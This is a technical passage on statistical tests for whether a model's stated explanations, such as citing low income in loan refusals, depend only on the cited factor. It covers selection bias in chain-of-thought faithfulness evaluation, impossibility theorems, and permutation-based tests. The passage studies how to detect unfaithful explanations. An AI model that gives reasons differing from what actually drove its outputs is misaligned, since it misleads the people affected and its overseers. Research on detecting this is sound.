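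Adding pseudo-concepts doesn't solve the problem of attribution. They are by construction uncorrelated with the labelled concepts, and adding uncorrelated columns to a least-squares regression leaves the other coefficients unchanged. They improve the prediction for each review, which probably explains the smaller errors. But the regression still counts the part of a missing concept that is correlated with a labelled one as the labelled concept's effect. For the loans, no calculation of this kind can separate the effect of area from that of an unlabelled property that is more common in A.

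What a researcher can do is work out how strong a missing factor would have to be. Lin and colleagues do this for the effects of language with a "robustness value", which measures how much explanatory power the chosen representation of the text could be missing before an estimated effect might have the wrong sign. A simple version works for the 20-point gap in the table. If a single yes/no factor explains the whole gap, then

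gap = (difference in how common the factor is) × (its effect on the rate of E).

Loan size could explain the 20-point gap because 50 points times 40 points is 20 points (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). A factor that is only 25 points more common in A would have to raise the rate of E by 80 points, and one that is less than 20 points more common couldn't explain the whole gap by itself. If every other property anyone can think of falls well short of explaining the gap, area becomes a more likely explanation. This doesn't rule out several small factors acting together, which is a real possibility with text.

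### Whether to hold the decision fixed

D needs separate treatment because it is an output of the model. When the model decides before it explains, area can affect the explanation through the decision. D is then a mediator, a variable on the path from a cause to its effect.

Suppose the model refuses 75% of low-income applicants from area A and 50% from area B. In both areas, it cites low income in 90% of refusals and 20% of approvals. Its explanations therefore cite low income for 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 20% = 72.5% of these applicants in A and 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55% in B. The citation rate differs by 17.5 points between areas when we condition on income alone. When we also condition on the decision, the rate is the same in both areas.

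Leaving the decision D out of the conditioning set tests whether area affects the explanations people receive by any route. Including it tests whether people with the same income and the same decision receive different reasons depending on where they live. The test without D is the natural choice for a claim that only income mattered, because an explanation that varies with area through a biased decision still varies with area. Conditioning on D helps show whether the fault arises when the model decides or when it explains. If a lender explains only its refusals, only the test with D is possible, because every explanation in the log is for a refusal.

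Holding D fixed can make area and credit history related among refused applicants, even if they are unrelated among all low-income applicants. Suppose living in A and having a poor credit history both count against an applicant. Refused applicants from B then tend to have worse credit than refused applicants from A, because their area didn't count against them and something else must have. If the explanations also respond to credit history, they will differ between areas within the refused group, even if area has no direct effect on them. D is a collider here, a variable that two others affect, and conditioning on a collider makes its causes dependent.

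The test that conditions on D is still useful. If both outputs depended only on income, D and E together would be independent of area given income, which implies E ⟂ U | C, D. A rejection is therefore evidence against the claim that both outputs depend only on income, but it doesn't prove that area affects the explanation directly.

All this assumes that the decision D comes before the explanation E. When a model writes out its reasoning and then answers, E influences D instead. Holding D fixed then selects explanations by the decision they led to, rather than removing an intermediate step.

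### Keeping only some of the cases

Researchers often select cases without thinking of it as conditioning. For example, to test the claim "I refused because of low income", they might keep only the cases whose explanations cite income. E is then the same in every case, so they can test only whether D varies with area.

Take 400 applicants with the same income, 200 from each area. The model refuses exactly half of them in both areas, so D is independent of U. Its explanation cites income if it refuses the applicant (D = 1) or if the applicant lives in A (U = 1):

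| Area | Decision | Applications | Kept because the explanation cites income |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (U = 0) | Refused (D = 1) | 100 | 100 |
| B (U = 0) | Approved (D = 0) | 100 | 0 |
| A (U = 1) | Refused (D = 1) | 100 | 100 |
| A (U = 1) | Approved (D = 0) | 100 | 100 |

The model's decisions don't depend on area, but among the cases kept, it refused 100% of applicants from B and 50% of those from A, which looks like severe discrimination against B. The selection has also hidden the real fault, which is that the explanations for approvals cite income for everybody in A and nobody in B. To illustrate how selection can create a misleading association, Keith and colleagues describe a college that gives scholarships only to students with unusual musical talent or high grades. Even if talent and grades are unrelated among students in general, a scholarship holder with no musical talent almost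 certainly has high grades.

Selecting cases by a rule that uses only the input does not bias the test. If the explanations depend only on income and noise, they still do so among applicants under 30, or among those who want more than $10,000. Bias can arise when the rule uses the model's outputs or anything that follows from them. For example, a file of customer complaints includes only people who complained, which they did because of the decision and the reason they were given, and people in one area may complain more readily than people in the other.

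One common harmful rule is to measure faithfulness only on questions the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured how much this changes the result. They gave models arithmetic problems made of linked steps, then changed an intermediate value and checked whether the model reached the correct new answer. They call this compliance and use it to measure faithfulness. Because a program could compute every new answer, they could score compliance on all problems, including those the model originally got wrong.

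For GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, compliance was 50.7% over all 1,000 problems and 58.1% over the 51.5% that it had answered correctly. The selection therefore raised the score by 7.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 to 10.4. The difference always equals

covariance of compliance and correctness ÷ share of correct answers,

so it disappears when the two are uncorrelated or when every answer is correct. Three other models also had positive gaps, of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, though the intervals for the two smallest included zero.

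Pan and Pan describe two ways the gap could arise. Hard problems may lower both correctness and compliance, so keeping only correct answers selects for easier problems. Or correctness may be a collider, because a model can get an answer right by following its written reasoning or by taking a shortcut, and keeping only correct answers makes the two dependent. Their data partly support the first explanation. Differences in the number of editable steps accounted for 42.8% of the gap for GLM-5.3, and the rest remains unexplained. They detected no shortcuts in the main runs, so the experiment demonstrates a selection effect but not collider bias. It also relied on edited problems, and most natural data offer no way to compute the right response to a change.

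Among the 18 papers that Pan and Pan reviewed, some analyses used only correct answers, one used only cases where the model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning, and another used only cases where a hint had changed the answer. Young's comparison of automated coders used cases of this last kind. These choices may suit the question being studied, but the resulting rates describe only the selected cases, not the model's explanations in general.

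### When the uncited factor hardly varies

Every comparison so far needs applicants from both areas at each level of whatever is held fixed, a condition researchers call overlap. The original 400 applications met it, with 160 low-income applicants from A and 40 from B. If the low-income band instead had 190 from A and 10 from B, the simple rule would need a gap of about 25 points rather than 14 to keep its false alarms near 5%. It would then detect a difference between true rates of 80% and 60% only 37% of the time, down from 75%. With 198 applicants from A and two from B, it would reject only if neither applicant from B received an explanation citing income, which happens in 16% of samples when B's true rate is 60%.

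Each added property makes overlap worse. Holding loan size fixed in the earlier table left only 10 applicants from B with large loans. Twenty yes/no properties have over a million combinations, so almost every applicant would have a combination that no other applicant shared. In *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, Zhang and Cai (2025) simulated data in which a single confounder affected who received a treatment, and treated and untreated cases overlapped well. When they replaced the confounder with many sparse features, like those produced by word counts, the estimated probabilities of treatment moved towards 0 and 1, and moved further as the number of features grew. The features made the treated and untreated groups look more different than they were on the confounder itself.

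Embeddings have the same problem, but it is harder to see. Let R be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when predicting the area from the conditioning set. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) prove in *The Confounder Trap* that the share of applicants for whom each area has a probability of at least α is at most R/α, because the classifier's chance of error on each such applicant is at least α. If a classifier can predict the area from an embedding with 1% error, at most 10% of applicants have at least a one-in-ten chance of coming from each area. The test would depend almost entirely on those applicants. A researcher can check for this before looking at any explanations by training a classifier to predict U from the conditioning set and seeing how often its predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

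Neubrander and colleagues suggest removing the words that define U before computing the embedding. For product reviews, where U is whether the review is positive, this means masking "loved" and "hated" but keeping "book" and "movie". They advise against erasing everything that predicts U, because that would also erase confounders. Masking works best when a short list of words defines the factor. If the factor is area, one could delete the address, but the name of a local employer or school may still reveal it. Similarly, an article can reveal which politician it is about without naming him.

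When overlap fails only in part of the data, the test can still cover the rest. If low incomes occur almost only in area A and high incomes almost only in area B, but middle incomes are common in both, the researcher can compare the areas within the middle band and limit the conclusion to middle earners. The result does not apply to low earners, who are the most likely to be told that their income was too low.

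In the worst case, C and U each determine the other. Janzing and colleagues consider a function that uses one input and ignores a second input that always equals the first. A common method for dividing credit among inputs gives the ignored one half the credit if it fills in missing inputs from their observed correlations. A conditional independence test cannot be run on such data, because fixing income also fixes area. A model that follows income and one that follows area would then produce identical logs, no matter how long the lender kept them.

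## Why no test works without assumptions

When income fixes area exactly, no log can show which of the two a model follows. A milder form of this problem appears whenever the cited factor is continuous, even if both areas are common at every income. Exact incomes rarely match, so a comparison "at the same income" compares people with slightly different incomes, and the researcher has to assume that the difference doesn't matter. Some assumption of this kind is provably unavoidable.

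### Shuffling works when nothing is held fixed

Testing ordinary independence needs no such assumption. In the 400 invented applications, the two areas differed by 42 points. To test only whether the explanations vary with area, a researcher can shuffle the 400 areas among the applicants, recompute the gap, and repeat this many times. If area and explanation are independent, the real allocation of areas is as likely as any shuffled one to produce a large gap, so its gap lands among the largest 5% at most 5% of the time. This permutation test keeps its level at any sample size, whatever the distributions of E and U.

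Permutation tests can also be powerful. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) includes a proof that one such test detects every kind of dependence once the sample is large enough, while keeping its false positive rate within the chosen level.

With income held fixed, the researcher can shuffle the cards only among people with the same income. If no two people have the same income, no card can move. The researcher could shuffle among people with similar incomes, but this loses the guarantee, because people from A and B may still differ in income within each income bracket.

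### The theorem

A better test cannot solve this problem. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2019) consider all joint distributions of E, U and C that have a density, which roughly means that the probability is spread out rather than concentrated on particular values. They prove that if a test's type I error is at most α for every such distribution in which E ⟂ U | C holds, then its power is at most α against every such distribution in which E ⟂ U | C fails. This is true at every sample size, even if the test uses random numbers and all three variables are confined to a limited range.

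A test at the 5% level therefore never has power above 5%, which a researcher could match by ignoring the log and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

The theorem also implies that if a test detects some real dependence in 75% of samples, there are conditionally independent distributions on which it raises a false alarm in 75% of samples, or as close to 75% as one likes. Every useful test therefore exceeds its stated false-alarm rate on some distributions, though not necessarily on a particular lender's log.

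Shah and Peters contrast this with testing ordinary independence. No test of ordinary independence detects every kind of dependence equally well, but a researcher can still control false alarms and give up only some power. With a continuous C, the researcher has to give up control of false alarms for some of the distributions in the null hypothesis.

### Information in the thirtieth decimal place

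An example from He and colleagues shows the source of the problem. C is drawn from a normal distribution. E is a score equal to the digit in C's thirtieth decimal place plus some noise, and U is the same digit plus separate noise. E and U have a correlation of about 0.89, and neither shows any visible relation to C. But C contains the digit, which is all that E and U have in common, so they are exactly independent given C (E ⟂ U | C).

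If the shared digit comes from a ten-sided die instead of from C, E and U are as strongly correlated as before, but C no longer contains the digit, so E ⟂ U | C is false. The two data sets look the same unless the thirtieth decimal place is inspected, so a test that ignores this place will reject E ⟂ U | C almost equally often in both cases. If it raises false alarms at most 5% of the time when the digit comes from C, it detects the real dependence at most about 5% of the time when the digit comes from the die.

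A test that looks at the thirtieth place would miss the digit if it were in the fortieth. The researcher chooses the test first, and for any test there is some distribution on which it fails.

Shah and Peters turn this into a general construction. They start with any test and any distribution in which E and U are dependent given C. They write all three variables in binary, truncate each after many digits, and append the digits of U to the end of C. The new C is almost the same number as the old one, but anyone who knows it exactly can read U from it. Learning U separately therefore adds nothing about E, so E ⟂ U | C holds. Finally, they add a small amount of noise to each variable to give the distribution a density, but not enough to garble the digits stored in C.

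It remains to show that the test rejects the altered data about as often as the original data. A test divides all possible data sets into those it rejects and those it doesn't. If the rejected ones form a finite number of boxes, a shift much smaller than the boxes rarely moves a data set across an edge, so the rejection rate hardly changes. For a more complicated test, boxes only approximate the rejected region, and the altered data might fall in places where the approximation is wrong. Shah and Peters therefore consider many ways to store the digits, which produce data sets that barely overlap, and show that at least one of these ways avoids those places.

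### A yes/no area doesn't help

Shah and Peters point out that their theorem needs only C to be continuous, so testing is no easier in the loan example, where E and U are both yes/no variables. It doesn't matter how simple U is, because the information is stored in C.

A construction that Sutherland uses shows how this can happen with loans. We divide the range of incomes into very narrow strips. In the odd-numbered strips, 80% of applicants come from A, and the explanations cite income for 80% of applicants from either area. In the even-numbered strips, both figures are 20%. Within each strip E and U are independent, so the explanations depend on income alone, though in a bizarre way. But over the whole log, they cite income for 68% of applicants from A (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 32% of those from B.

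Suppose a second model cites income for 68% of applicants from A and 32% from B, whatever their income, and that half the applicants at every income come from each area. Someone who knew where the strips were could tell the two models apart. For example, they could count the applicants who live in A, fall in an odd strip and are told that income was the reason, plus those who live in B, fall in an even strip and aren't told this. Together, these groups make up an expected 64% of applicants under the first model and 34% under the second. But if there are far more strips than applicants, nearly every applicant is alone in their strip. As the strips get narrower, the probability that any given test rejects the first model approaches the probability that it rejects the second. The first model's explanations depend only on income and the second's don't, so the test can't be reliably right about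 both.

### Rounding doesn't help when incomes rarely repeat

Incomes on a form are usually whole dollars, so no thirtieth decimal place reaches the model. The strips in the last example could still be one dollar wide. If each dollar figure occurs at most once in the log, nobody can check whether the model treats neighbouring figures alike.

Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2022), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, show that repeated values of C are what counts, and not whether C is continuous. Let n be the number of applicants in the log. Pick any number J that is at least n(n − 1), and let ρ be the probability that J applicants drawn at random all have different incomes. If a test keeps its level α for all conditionally independent distributions with a discrete C, its power is at most

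α × ρ + (1 − ρ) + n(n − 1)/J.

When repeats are rare enough, ρ stays close to 1 even for a huge J, and the bound falls to about α. But for 400 applicants and a level of 5%, the bound falls to 7% only if income has about 10¹⁶ equally likely values. For incomes in whole dollars up to $100,000, the bound rules out nothing. Yet 400 applicants spread evenly over that range would include, on average, less than one pair with identical incomes, so a test restricted to exact matches would have almost no pairs to compare.

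In *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements*, Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues (2026) study rounding by considering tests whose measurements are never exact but can be made as precise as necessary. These tests may also suspend judgement when a measurement is too close to call. They prove that if C varies continuously and nothing else is assumed, no such test is certain to settle on the right answer about conditional independence, however much data it gets.

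Sorting incomes into a few wide bands produces repeats, but it also brings back the false gaps caused by recording income too coarsely.

### Promises about large samples

Many tests in use promise less than the theorem demands. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of level, here with 5% as the figure:

1. **Finite-sample level.** At every sample size, the type I error is at most 5% for every conditionally independent distribution.
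2. **Uniform asymptotic level.** The error may exceed 5% in small samples. But for any margin, say one point, there is a sample size beyond which it stays below 6% for all these distributions at once.
3. **Pointwise asymptotic level.** For each distribution, the error eventually comes down to 5%, but the sample size this takes depends on the distribution and has no upper limit.

Shah and Peters' theorem also rules out useful tests with a uniform asymptotic level. It does not rule out tests with a pointwise asymptotic level, but that guarantee is of little use for a log of 400 applications. As Sutherland notes, at any given sample size there may still be distributions for which such a test's false alarm rate exceeds its level by 50 percentage points.

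Yet researchers routinely rely on tests with only a pointwise level. The t-test, the standard way to check whether an average is zero, is one of them if the only assumption is that the variance is finite. Suppose a quantity is usually close to 1 but once in a million times is close to −999,999. Its true average is about zero, but 400 observations will almost certainly average about 1. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no useful test of a zero average can have a uniform level over all distributions with finite variance. The t-test is still consistent against every alternative, so its power approaches 100% as the sample grows, whatever the true nonzero average.

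For a while, conditional independence seemed to be similar, but researchers later found problems in two proofs that supported this. In 2012 Györfi and Walk published a test that they claimed would always reach the right answer eventually, but in 2021 Neykov and colleagues found a mistake in the proof. A 2011 paper by Zhang and colleagues, which introduced a popular kernel test, sketched a proof of a result that would also imply a test with a pointwise level and consistency against every alternative. Sutherland reports that this sketch is wrong too, and one of its authors has agreed that it has a gap. These errors didn't show that the claims were false, so the question stayed open.

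In September 2026 Sutherland showed that no test with a pointwise level is consistent against every alternative. For any test with pointwise level α and any margin, however small, there is a distribution in which E and U are dependent given C but the test's power eventually stays within that margin of α. The two earlier claims therefore cannot be repaired without extra assumptions. The result also settles a question Boeken and colleagues had left open, whether assuming a density would be enough to make their finite-precision tests work. The result is very recent, but Sutherland derives it in three different ways, which makes an undetected error less likely.

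The main proof uses the narrow strips again. It divides the range of incomes into infinitely many sections, each with far fewer applicants than the one before. In the first section, it starts with a real dependence between E and U and finds a sample size at which the test often detects it. It then replaces the dependence with strips so narrow that, at this sample size, the test rejects almost as often. It does the same in the second section with a larger sample, but gives that section so few applicants that the first result hardly changes. Repeating this for every section produces a single distribution in which E and U are independent given C. If the test is consistent against every alternative, it keeps falsely rejecting independence on this distribution at larger and larger sample sizes, so it has no pointwise level.

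Sutherland also proves something more encouraging, which has no counterpart for tests with a uniform level. Let Δ measure how strongly E and U depend on each other given C, from 0 for independence up to 1. She shows that some measures of this kind can be estimated from data without further assumptions, with an error that vanishes as the sample grows. Choose a threshold δ, compute the estimate Δ̂, and reject with probability

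α + (1 − α) × min(1, Δ̂/δ).

With a level of 5%, a threshold of 0.1 and a large sample, the test rejects 5% of the time under independence, 24% of the time if Δ is 0.02, and practically always if Δ is 0.1 or more. So it has a pointwise level of 5% and power above 5% against every alternative, though the power can be as little as 6% if Δ is 0.001. Lowering the threshold as the sample grows would eventually detect every dependence, but the test would lose its pointwise level.

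The word "pointwise" matters more to an auditor than the difference between "some power" and "consistent". An auditor can't tell from this result how large a sample is needed, because that depends on how quickly the distributions of E and U change with income.

### Assumptions that make a test possible

A researcher who wants a guarantee has to exclude distributions like the one with the strips. Several assumptions do this, and the researcher has to justify each one using what is known about incomes, applicants and the model.

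The test is safest when C takes only a few values, each of which occurs often. If the application form asks for one of five income brackets, and the model sees only the bracket, the researcher can shuffle areas within each bracket and have the full guarantee of a permutation test. This condition is easy to verify because it depends only on the form. The guarantee doesn't hold if the model sees exact incomes and the researcher groups them into brackets afterwards.

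Knowing the distribution of U given C is also enough. Here this means knowing what share of applicants at each income live in A, for instance that 62% of those who earn $31,400 do. The strips then cause no confusion, because the researcher knows how the share from A jumps up and down and can allow for it. Nobody knows these shares exactly, but a lender may have a large archive of old applications from which to estimate them. The estimates require only incomes and areas, not explanations, so the researcher can use many more files than the log being tested contains.

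A third possibility is to assume that distributions change smoothly with C, so that people with nearly equal incomes can stand in for people with equal ones. Kim and colleagues worked out what this buys for a test that sorts incomes into bins and shuffles within them. Under one version of the assumption, the type I error is at most

α + constant × √n × L² × h²,

where h is the width of the widest bin and L limits how fast the distributions of E and U may change with income. Surprisingly, more data makes the level harder to keep, because a larger sample can reveal smaller differences within a bin. Going from 400 to 40,000 applicants multiplies √n by ten, so the bins have to be about 3.2 times narrower to keep the same bound. But narrower bins hold fewer applicants, which costs power.

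The researcher has to supply L, a limit on the speed of change that applies to all the distributions under consideration. Assuming only that the distributions change continuously isn't enough, because Sutherland's result still holds when the test has to keep its level only for distributions that do. Boeken and colleagues show that the limit is needed for only one of the two variables, so either E or U, but not both, may change abruptly with income. They also show that, given enough data, the limit can itself be tested, though finding that it is wrong leaves the question about E and U open.

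Smoothness can fail in ordinary ways. Suppose the branch in A rounds incomes to the nearest thousand, the branch in B doesn't, and the model treats round figures as less reliable. Incomes of $40,000 and $40,130 then tend to come from different areas and get different explanations. A test that treats these incomes as equal will tend to reject, even though the explanations depend only on the exact figure. That result would be reasonable, because a person told "because of low income" understands that the amount was too low, not that it ended in three zeros. To some extent, the smoothness of E is part of the explanation's meaning.

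The same is true of a monotone relation, the assumption in Hore, Soloff and colleagues (2026), *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity*. For the loans, the assumption is that a higher income never makes the explanation more likely to blame low income. This excludes the strips, where the rate keeps going up and down, but it permits a sudden drop at a cutoff such as $30,000, which smoothness would not. Nobody has to choose a limit on how fast the rate can change, and the test that Hore and colleagues build on the assumption has a finite-sample level. The basic idea is to look for pairs of applicants where the explanation blames income for the richer one but not for the poorer one. If this happens often when the richer applicant is from A and the poorer one is from B, income alone can't easily account for it.

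Because the test assumes monotonicity, a rejection is evidence only that independence and monotonicity don't both hold. Hore and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where there is good reason to expect monotonicity. Monotonicity could fail for the loans if richer applicants ask for much larger amounts and the model's decision depends on income relative to the size of the loan.

Finally, a researcher can assume that regressions predict E and U from C accurately enough. For one family of tests, Shah and Peters require the product of the two mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n, along with some milder conditions. It is enough for each error to shrink faster than 1/√n, and one prediction can be worse if the other is better. These conditions are modest when C is a single number and the regression curves aren't too jagged. For the loans, the researcher needs a good estimate of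 how often explanations blame income at each income level, and of what share of applicants at that level comes from A. The researcher still needs assumptions, since no regression method can find a pattern like the strips. Shah and Peters argue that this approach helps because it turns the choice of a test into the choice of a prediction method, which researchers have far more experience with.

### The more common failure

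Real logs rarely encode an applicant's area in the last digits of their income. He and colleagues therefore argue that the theorem, though correct, doesn't explain why tests of conditional independence so often go wrong in practice. They blame poor estimates of how E and U depend on C. They prove that if a researcher knew these two relations exactly, a simple kernel test would have a finite-sample level and be consistent against every alternative, so the difficulty for tests of this type lies entirely in estimating the relations.

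Small errors in the estimates can cause frequent false alarms when the sample is large. Suppose that, at every income, the explanations cite income for about 80% of applicants and about 80% of applicants live in A. The researcher's estimates of both rates are five points too high at some incomes and five points too low at the others. Because the two errors always have the same sign, the product of what is left of E and U after subtracting the estimates averages 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 instead of zero. With 400 applicants, this is small compared with chance variation, and a test of whether the average product is zero has a false alarm rate of 6% instead of 5%. With 40,000 applicants and the same errors, the rate is 88%.

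He and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in simulations. When they estimated the relations from 200 cases, the type I error of a kernel test rose sharply in some settings, but with 1,000 cases it stayed under control in all of them. In another simulation, where C had several components, the test rejected a true null hypothesis 10% of the time in one version and 21% in another.

The theorem means that no amount of data removes the need for an assumption, so the researcher has to choose one that suits the cited factor and defend it. Estimation errors shrink with more data and better prediction methods, but a longer log also makes the test more sensitive to whatever error remains. The errors have to shrink fast enough to offset this. A researcher who tests more applications without improving the estimates will get more false alarms.

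## Tests that shuffle or resample the uncited factor

If the application form offers only two income bands and the model sees only the band, a researcher can test E ⟂ U | C without assuming anything about how explanations change with income. In the first version of the 400 applications, the explanations depended on income alone. In the version below they also depend on area, but only among people with low incomes:

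| Income (C) | Area (U) | Applications | Explanation blames income (E) | Rate | Expected if E ⟂ U given C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A | 160 | 136 | 85% | 128 |
| Low | B | 40 | 24 | 60% | 32 |
| High | A | 40 | 4 | 10% | 4 |
| High | B | 160 | 16 | 10% | 16 |

The explanations still cite income for 160 of the 200 low-income applicants, or 80%. If area made no difference, that rate would apply to both areas, giving expected counts of 128 and 32.

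### Shuffling within each income band

If the explanations don't depend on area once income is fixed, the areas within an income band could have gone to its applicants in any order. A researcher can therefore shuffle the areas of the 200 low-income applicants among those applicants, and do the same for the 200 high-income applicants, without changing anyone's income or explanation.

Next comes a statistic T that grows with the evidence against independence. A simple choice counts the applicants from A whose explanations blame income and measures how far this count is from its average over all shuffles. The real count is 136 + 4 = 140 and the average is 128 + 4 = 132, so T = 8. The p-value is the share of permitted shuffles, including the real arrangement, that do at least as well:

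p = (number of shuffles with T at least as large as the real T) ÷ (number of shuffles).

The test rejects when p is at most the level. Here p is about 0.008, so a 5% test rejects.

There are too many shuffles to list, so a computer draws some at random, say 999, and reports (1 + the number with T at least as large) ÷ 1,000. If the log has several explanations per application, the shuffle has to reassign areas by application, not by explanation.

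Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that this test keeps its level at every sample size and for any choice of T. They apply the argument for an ordinary permutation test within each band.

### The same test by formula

The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test approximates this shuffle with a formula. In each band, it compares the number of applicants from A whose explanations blame income with the expected number. It then adds the differences, squares the total, and divides by the variance that shuffling would produce. With N applicants in a band, that variance is

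(number from A × number from B × number blamed × number not blamed) ÷ (N² × (N − 1)).

1. The low band has a difference of 136 − 128 = 8 and a variance of (160 × 40 × 160 × 40) ÷ (200² × 199) = 5.15.
2. The high band has a difference of 4 − 4 = 0 and a variance of (40 × 160 × 20 × 180) ÷ (200² × 199) = 2.89.
3. The statistic is (8 + 0)² ÷ (5.15 + 2.89) = 64 ÷ 8.04 = 7.96.

If E ⟂ U | C holds, this statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. That distribution exceeds 3.84 in 5% of samples and 7.96 in about 0.5%, so p is about 0.005. The shuffle gave 0.008 because the count takes only whole-number values, while the chi-squared curve is smooth. A common continuity correction reduces the difference from 8 to 7.5 before squaring, which lowers the statistic to 7.00 and raises p to 0.008, matching the shuffle.

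Because the formula adds the differences before squaring, differences with opposite signs can cancel. Suppose the high band had 0 of 40 applicants from A and 20 of 160 from B. The differences would be +8 and −4, the statistic would fall to 16 ÷ 8.04 = 1.99, and p would rise to 0.16, even though the explanations would now depend on area in both bands. Squaring each band's difference separately gives 64 ÷ 5.15 + 16 ÷ 2.89 = 18.0, and with two degrees of freedom p is about 0.0001. Adding first is more powerful, though, when the differences all have the same sign.

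The researcher has to choose which bands to test before looking at the explanations. In the table above, testing the low band alone would give a p of about 0.0009, because it leaves out the high band, which contributes only noise. But someone who picks the band after seeing where the gap is has in effect run two tests and reported the one with the lower p.

### Exact incomes and the width of the bins

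Hardly any two applicants have exactly the same income, so the researcher has to shuffle within bins of similar incomes. This is called the local permutation test, and the researcher computes p as before.

Bins that are too wide produce false rejections, because incomes within them still differ between the areas. Take a log with incomes spread evenly from $0 to $100,000. The chance that an explanation blames income falls steadily from 90% at the bottom to 10% at the top, and the share of applicants from A falls in the same way. At any exact income E and U are independent, so every rejection is a false alarm. For a 5% test that adds up the differences across bins, the approximate false alarm rates are:

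| Bins | Width | 400 applicants | 40,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50,000 | 25% | 100% |
| 5 | $20,000 | 6% | 55% |
| 10 | $10,000 | 5% | 8% |
| 20 | $5,000 | 5% | 5% |

The limit from Kim and colleagues implies that the longer log needs narrower bins. They also prove that if the bins are much too wide, at least one local permutation test has a type I error close to 100%, so this requirement is not an artefact of their method.

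Guaranteeing the level for every statistic takes much narrower bins than the table suggests. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the limit α + Lh√(2n), where h is the bin width, n the number of applicants and L a cap on how fast the distribution of U changes with income. In this log, keeping the excess over α below one percentage point with 400 applicants would take bins about $37 wide. Around 86% of applicants would then be alone in their bin, so shuffling couldn't move them and the test would have very little power. The limit is pessimistic because it covers the worst statistic and the worst distribution that L allows.

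Kim and colleagues reduce the trade-off by using two bin widths. They shuffle within narrow bins, which helps control the false positive rate, but compute the statistic over wider bins, which recovers much of the power.

### Bins that follow the data

Fixed bins also waste data because some are crowded while others hold one applicant or none. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence: an adaptive binning perspective*, let the researcher choose the bins after seeing the incomes but not the areas or explanations. The simplest version sorts all applicants by income and pairs those with adjacent incomes, so that everybody has a partner. If C has several components, a clustering method can form the groups instead.

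With pairs and yes/no variables, a pair is informative only when its members differ in both area and explanation. In an informative pair, only one applicant was told that income was the reason. If area doesn't matter, that applicant is about equally likely to be from A or B. Suppose a log of 400 has 40 informative pairs, and in 27 of them the applicant from A was the one told that income was the reason. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

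The coin isn't perfectly fair, because partners' incomes differ slightly. Chen and colleagues prove that for pairs the type I error is at most

α + 4 × (sum over pairs of: difference in the rate of E × difference in the share from A),

where each difference compares the two partners' exact incomes. In the log above, neighbours are about $250 apart, so each of these differences is about 0.2 percentage points. The sum adds about 0.6 points, and the type I error is at most about 5.6%, whatever the statistic. With 40,000 applicants, neighbours are so close that the excess drops below a hundredth of a point. More data now makes the level easier to keep, the reverse of what happens with bins of fixed width.

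The formula multiplies the two differences, so only one of them has to be small. Suppose the model blames income for 90% of applicants below $30,000 and 10% of those above. At most one pair straddles the cutoff, and the share from A hardly changes between its members, so the sum stays small. The impossibility theorem still applies. Chen and colleagues show that the average product within pairs shrinks to zero for every distribution of the usual kind, but it can do so arbitrarily slowly, so nobody can say in advance how long a log has to be.

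Pairing reduces power by a limited amount. In a model where E and U are numerical scores with normally distributed noise, a test with bins of m applicants has the same power as the best possible test run on a fraction (m − 1)/m of the data. That fraction is half for pairs and nine tenths for bins of ten. If the best possible test had 75% power, pairs would have about 46% and bins of ten about 70%. Chen and colleagues conclude that large bins are risky and gain little. But losing the equivalent of half the data matters to a researcher who can't extend a log of 400 applications. In the example, their general upper bound on the type I error for bins of ten is 56%, but the actual rate with the usual statistic would be very close to 5%. Bins of five or ten therefore seem reasonable if the researcher has good reason to think both rates change gradually.

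### Drawing synthetic areas

Shuffling uses the applicants themselves to represent what areas people with a given income tend to come from. If the researcher already knows the share from A at each income, they can do without bins. The conditional randomisation test, which Candès and others introduced in 2018, replaces the real areas with synthetic ones:

1. Estimate q(c), the share of applicants with income c who live in A, preferably from a large archive of other applications.
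2. Give every applicant in the log a synthetic area by tossing a weighted coin that lands on A with probability q(income). Don't look at the explanation.
3. Compute the statistic T on the log with the synthetic areas in place of the real ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say M.
5. Report p = (1 + number of copies with T at least as large as the real T) ÷ (1 + M).

If q is right and E ⟂ U | C holds, the real areas come from the same distribution as the M resampled sets, so the real T is equally likely to take any rank among the M + 1 values. The test's false-positive rate therefore stays at or below the chosen level at every sample size. The test doesn't require a model of E, so E can be a yes/no code, a score or a whole text.

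The choice of T doesn't affect this guarantee, but it greatly affects power. For the dependent version of the 400 applications, q is 80% in the low band and 20% in the high band. The count of applicants from A whose explanations cite income now gives a p of about 0.16, compared with 0.008 in the shuffle. Shuffling kept the number of applicants from A fixed, but with coin flips it varies from copy to copy, which adds noise to the count.

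A better statistic subtracts each income band's average rate before summing. Each low-income applicant from A adds 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 if the explanation cites income and 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 if it doesn't. In the high band, where the rate is 0.1, the values are 0.9 and −0.1. The total for the real data is again 8, but its standard deviation over the copies is 2.8 instead of 5.4, and p is about 0.005.

Subtracting the average also helps when q is wrong. In the version where the explanations depend only on income, the researcher might estimate that 75% of low-income applicants are in A when the true share is 80%. The synthetic copies then contain too few people from A, so the real count looks too high, and a 5% test on the count raises a false alarm in about a quarter of samples. With the adjusted statistic, the rate is about 4%. This protection fails if the estimated rates of E are wrong at the same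 incomes as q, as in the earlier example of the two five-point errors.

The test also doesn't help much when q is hard to estimate, as Kim and colleagues point out. An archive can provide q for income and area, but if C is the tone of a letter, somebody has to label the tone of every archived letter as well. The archive must also cover the same kind of applicants as the log.

### Keeping the real areas and weighting the shuffles

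The conditional permutation test, from a 2020 paper by Berrett and others, combines the two approaches. It shuffles the real areas across the whole log, choosing each arrangement in proportion to its probability under q.

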